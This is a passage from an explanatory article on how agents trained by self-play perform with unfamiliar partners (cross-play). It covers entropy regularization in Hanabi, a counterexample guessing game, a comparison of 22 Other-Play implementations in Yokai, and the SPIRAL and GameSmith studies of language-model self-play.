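Their three-action game, in which two runs can each earn 2 in self-play but −2 in cross-play, shows why this helps. Against a partner that acts at random, actions 1 and 2 each earn an average of (2 − 2 + 1) / 3 = 0.33, while action 3 always earns 1. Two learners can drift together towards action 1 or action 2 when α is small, but a large α keeps each partner random enough that action 3 remains the better choice. The shift happened between α = 1.0 and α = 1.2, and above that range separate runs were fully compatible.

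Random moves lower scores in Hanabi, so after training the researchers made each agent always take its most probable action. The next table compares agents trained with α = 0.01 and α = 0.05 (0.08 for five players). It shows average proportional losses, calculated from the published scores.

| Players | Small α, self-play | Small α, cross-play | Loss | Large α, self-play | Large α, cross-play | Loss |
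|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 37% | 24.48 | 24.45 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 86% | 24.48 | 24.28 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 99% | 24.34 | 24.10 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 99% | 23.32 | 21.27 | 8.8% |

The agents on both sides of the table trained by self-play, using the same algorithm (IPPO) and the same type of network. The drop came mostly from the small coefficient, so a researcher who tried only that setting might wrongly conclude that self-play can't produce agents that play Hanabi with unfamiliar partners. The researcher couldn't have detected the problem from self-play scores, which are slightly higher with the small coefficient for any number of players.

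With the small coefficient, the cross-play loss grows quickly as players are added. Forkel and colleagues define multiplayer cross-play as taking each player from a different training run, so a larger game has more independently trained agents and more chances for one to misread a hint.

Each result comes from only four seeds, or five in the five-player game, but the difference is far too large for chance to be a likely explanation. The researchers picked α = 0.05 because it gave the best cross-play score in an earlier experiment, then trained new seeds for the comparison instead of reusing the earlier ones. The two-player score of 24.45 beat the previous best of 24.30, which came from an algorithm designed for play with unfamiliar partners.

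The right value of α depends on the agent. Networks without a memory of earlier turns needed a much larger α than networks with one. In some kitchens of the cooking game Overcooked, cross-play kept improving up to α = 0.50, though earlier studies of the game had used at most 0.1. Agents trained with different values of α could play Hanabi together almost perfectly, as long as both values were large and fairly close.

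Entropy regularization seems to help in competitive games too. Forkel and colleagues point out that the policy-gradient methods that did well in Rudolph and colleagues' zero-sum experiments used increased entropy regularization. It may help for a different reason in competitive games, because an equilibrium policy often has to be unpredictable, as in rock-paper-scissors.

### Where randomness leads to the wrong plan

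Forkel and colleagues prove that every Dec-POMDP has a finite threshold for α above which training leads to the same policy from any starting point, so separate runs can't settle on different conventions. They assume that the agent stores separate probabilities for every history it could observe, and that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the paper also covered training with ordinary steps and noisy estimates, but the researchers found a mistake in that part of the proof and now offer that result only as a conjecture.

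The theorem doesn't say that the shared policy is a good one. With a very large α, it is almost random.

Their counterexample is a guessing game for two players, Alice and Bob, who share all rewards. Alice sees a pet that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. She can signal "on" or "off" without losing points, give up points to show Bob the pet, or end the game for 1 point. If she doesn't end the game, Bob either guesses which pet it is, for 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or declines to guess, for 1 point.

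In self-play, one run may use "on" to mean cat and another may use it to mean dog. Players from either run earn 10 points with their own partner and −10 with the other run's partner. The best plan for strangers is to show the pet. If showing it loses 3 points, the players earn 7, and strong entropy regularization leads separate runs to this plan. If it loses 8, they earn 2, which is still better than ending the game for 1, but strong entropy regularization fails to lead separate runs to the plan.

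The failure comes from Bob's random choices during training. Above the threshold, each action's probability is proportional to exp(value / α), where the value is the action's expected return. At α = 8.3, which worked when the penalty for showing the pet was 3 points, Bob sees the pet and then guesses correctly about 70 percent of the time, guesses wrongly 6 percent and declines 24 percent, for an average of 6.6 points. Subtracting a 3-point penalty leaves Alice and Bob with 3.6, which beats ending the game, but subtracting an 8-point penalty leaves them with −1.4, so Alice learns to end the game instead. Making Bob always choose his best action after training does not help, because by then Alice no longer shows him the pet.

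A smaller α would make Bob more reliable, but separate runs would then settle on conflicting signals. In this game, no value of α leads separate runs to the best plan for playing with an unfamiliar partner.

The method would also fail in the lever game, because the safe lever isn't the best response to a partner that acts almost at random. Forkel and colleagues found a similar problem in Yokai, a full-sized game, where the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when α was so large that the agents could hardly learn anything.

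### Twenty-two implementations of one method

Yokai is a cooperative game of memory and hints in which players look at face-down cards and try to group them by type. In August 2026, Wolski and colleagues used it to check whether testing with different seeds is a fair substitute for testing with different programmes. Two teams that agree on a learning method would still write their own code and make many small choices that the method's description leaves open.

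The method was Other-Play, from the same paper by Hu and colleagues as the lever game. It randomly relabels interchangeable options for each player during training. In the three-action game, an agent that always picks action 1 is therefore paired with a partner playing action 2 half the time, and averages 0. Action 3 has no counterpart to swap with, so it still earns 1. The drawback is that someone has to specify which options are interchangeable.

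Wolski and colleagues built 22 implementations by changing the type of network, the number of layers, the starting weights, the learning-rate schedule and other details known to affect PPO. They trained eight seeds of each, for a total of 176 runs. They discarded the 11 implementations that averaged less than 5 points in self-play and compared the remaining 11 in an 11-by-11 table. Each diagonal cell gives the average score for pairs of different seeds of the same implementation. Each of the other cells gives the average for all 64 pairs that combine a run of one implementation with a run of another.

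| Pairing | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same implementation, different seeds | 4.89 | 4.61 to 5.17 |
| Different implementations | 4.85 | 4.75 to 4.94 |

Changing the implementation lowered the score by only 0.04 points more than changing the seed did, well within the margin of error. If we treat the two averages as independent, the true difference could still be as large as about 0.3 points, or 7 percent of the score. So the one method studied did not do well across seeds and then poorly across implementations. Wolski and colleagues caution that this may not hold for other methods or other games.

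Excluding half of the implementations makes the result somewhat less reassuring. The filter is realistic, because an engineering team would also discard a programme that plays badly with itself, but it means the finding applies only to implementation details that leave an agent competent.

The 22 implementations also differ less than implementations by 22 separate teams would, because the same researchers wrote all of them, changing only details of the underlying PPO algorithm and leaving the Other-Play part unchanged. Independent teams might disagree about which options are interchangeable, or misread the method in different ways. Such differences seem more likely than a change in the learning-rate schedule to produce incompatible conventions.

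### Language models from different training pipelines

A tester can also change the entire training method. Lucas and Allen did this in 2022 with agents trained by different coordination algorithms, and recent work on language models includes an example in a competitive setting.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models by self-play on three zero-sum games (tic-tac-toe, a small poker game and a negotiation game) to improve their general reasoning. The same model plays both sides, and its instructions specify its role. One model's average on eight reasoning tests rose from 34.0 to 44.5 percent, although it was trained only on the games. Liu and colleagues also trained models against fixed opponents, and report that these models learned to exploit the opponents' static strategies instead of continuing to improve.

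Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GAMESMITH*, argued that SPIRAL's three games are too few and had a language model write 26 more. Their model first imitated a larger model's play and then trained by self-play. For comparison, they trained another copy of the same starting model in the same two stages on only the three SPIRAL games, using SPIRAL's self-play method.

The two finished models played each other on 54 game variants that neither had trained on. They played 40 episodes of each variant, with each model in each seat for half of them, and the researchers grouped the episodes into best-of-three series. The GameSmith model won 62.7 percent of the 702 series.

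This result mainly shows which model is stronger, and is not a cross-play drop. Other results in the study also suggest a difference in ordinary skill. The SPIRAL-trained model lost a quarter of its games on grids by choosing an occupied cell or exceeding its text limit, errors that would lose against any opponent. It won 26 percent of the series on grids, compared with about 43 percent of the other series.

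Li and colleagues also tested both models against a third one that neither had trained with. The GameSmith model won 42.5 percent of these series and the SPIRAL-trained model 33.5 percent. Before self-play, when both had only imitated the larger model, they won 39.7 and 26.7 percent. The GameSmith model was therefore already ahead at that point, and its lead shrank from 13 to 9 points during self-play.

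The study trained each pipeline once per starting model, so it doesn't measure how much the result varies between seeds. Repeating the runs would take a lot of compute. The twelve self-play runs in the main comparison took about 9,100 GPU hours, or roughly 760 each, so training both pipelines with five seeds for a single model would take about 7,600.

### Choosing what should differ

The table sets out the choices in these studies, from the narrowest to the widest.

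| What differs | Example | What a drop could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | NOMAD's five driving runs | The runs have settled on different conventions or adapted to their own partners |
| Seed and implementation | Other-Play in Yokai | The method leaves an important choice to the engineer |
| One teammate's algorithm | The DDQN substitute in the drone team | The team relies on its usual member, or the substitute is weak |
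| Whole training pipeline | GameSmith against SPIRAL | The agents differ in skill, training experience or habits |

A test in which more differs between training runs is closer to what agents will meet after deployment, but its result is harder to explain. Changing one thing at a time makes it easier to tell what caused a drop. In Yokai, the drop from self-play to cross-play within an implementation measures the effect of a new seed, and the further drop between implementations measures the effect of new code.

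The same approach works for two training methods in a cooperative game. Suppose agents from separate runs of method A average 20 points with one another, and agents from separate runs of method B average 16. If skill averaged out, mixed pairs would score about 18. If they score 12 instead, mixing the methods lowers the score by about 6 points, on top of any drop from changing the seed. This calculation doesn't work in a zero-sum game, where a tester can instead look for individual lopsided results or use a common third opponent, as Li and colleagues did.

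What should differ between training runs also depends on which unfamiliar agents an agent will meet. If a company retrains its own cars and lets old and new versions share the road, a test with different seeds may be nearly enough. That test is too narrow for Hu and colleagues' example of cars from different firms. NOMAD's five runs use the same code and imitate the same human drivers, while two firms would probably share neither.
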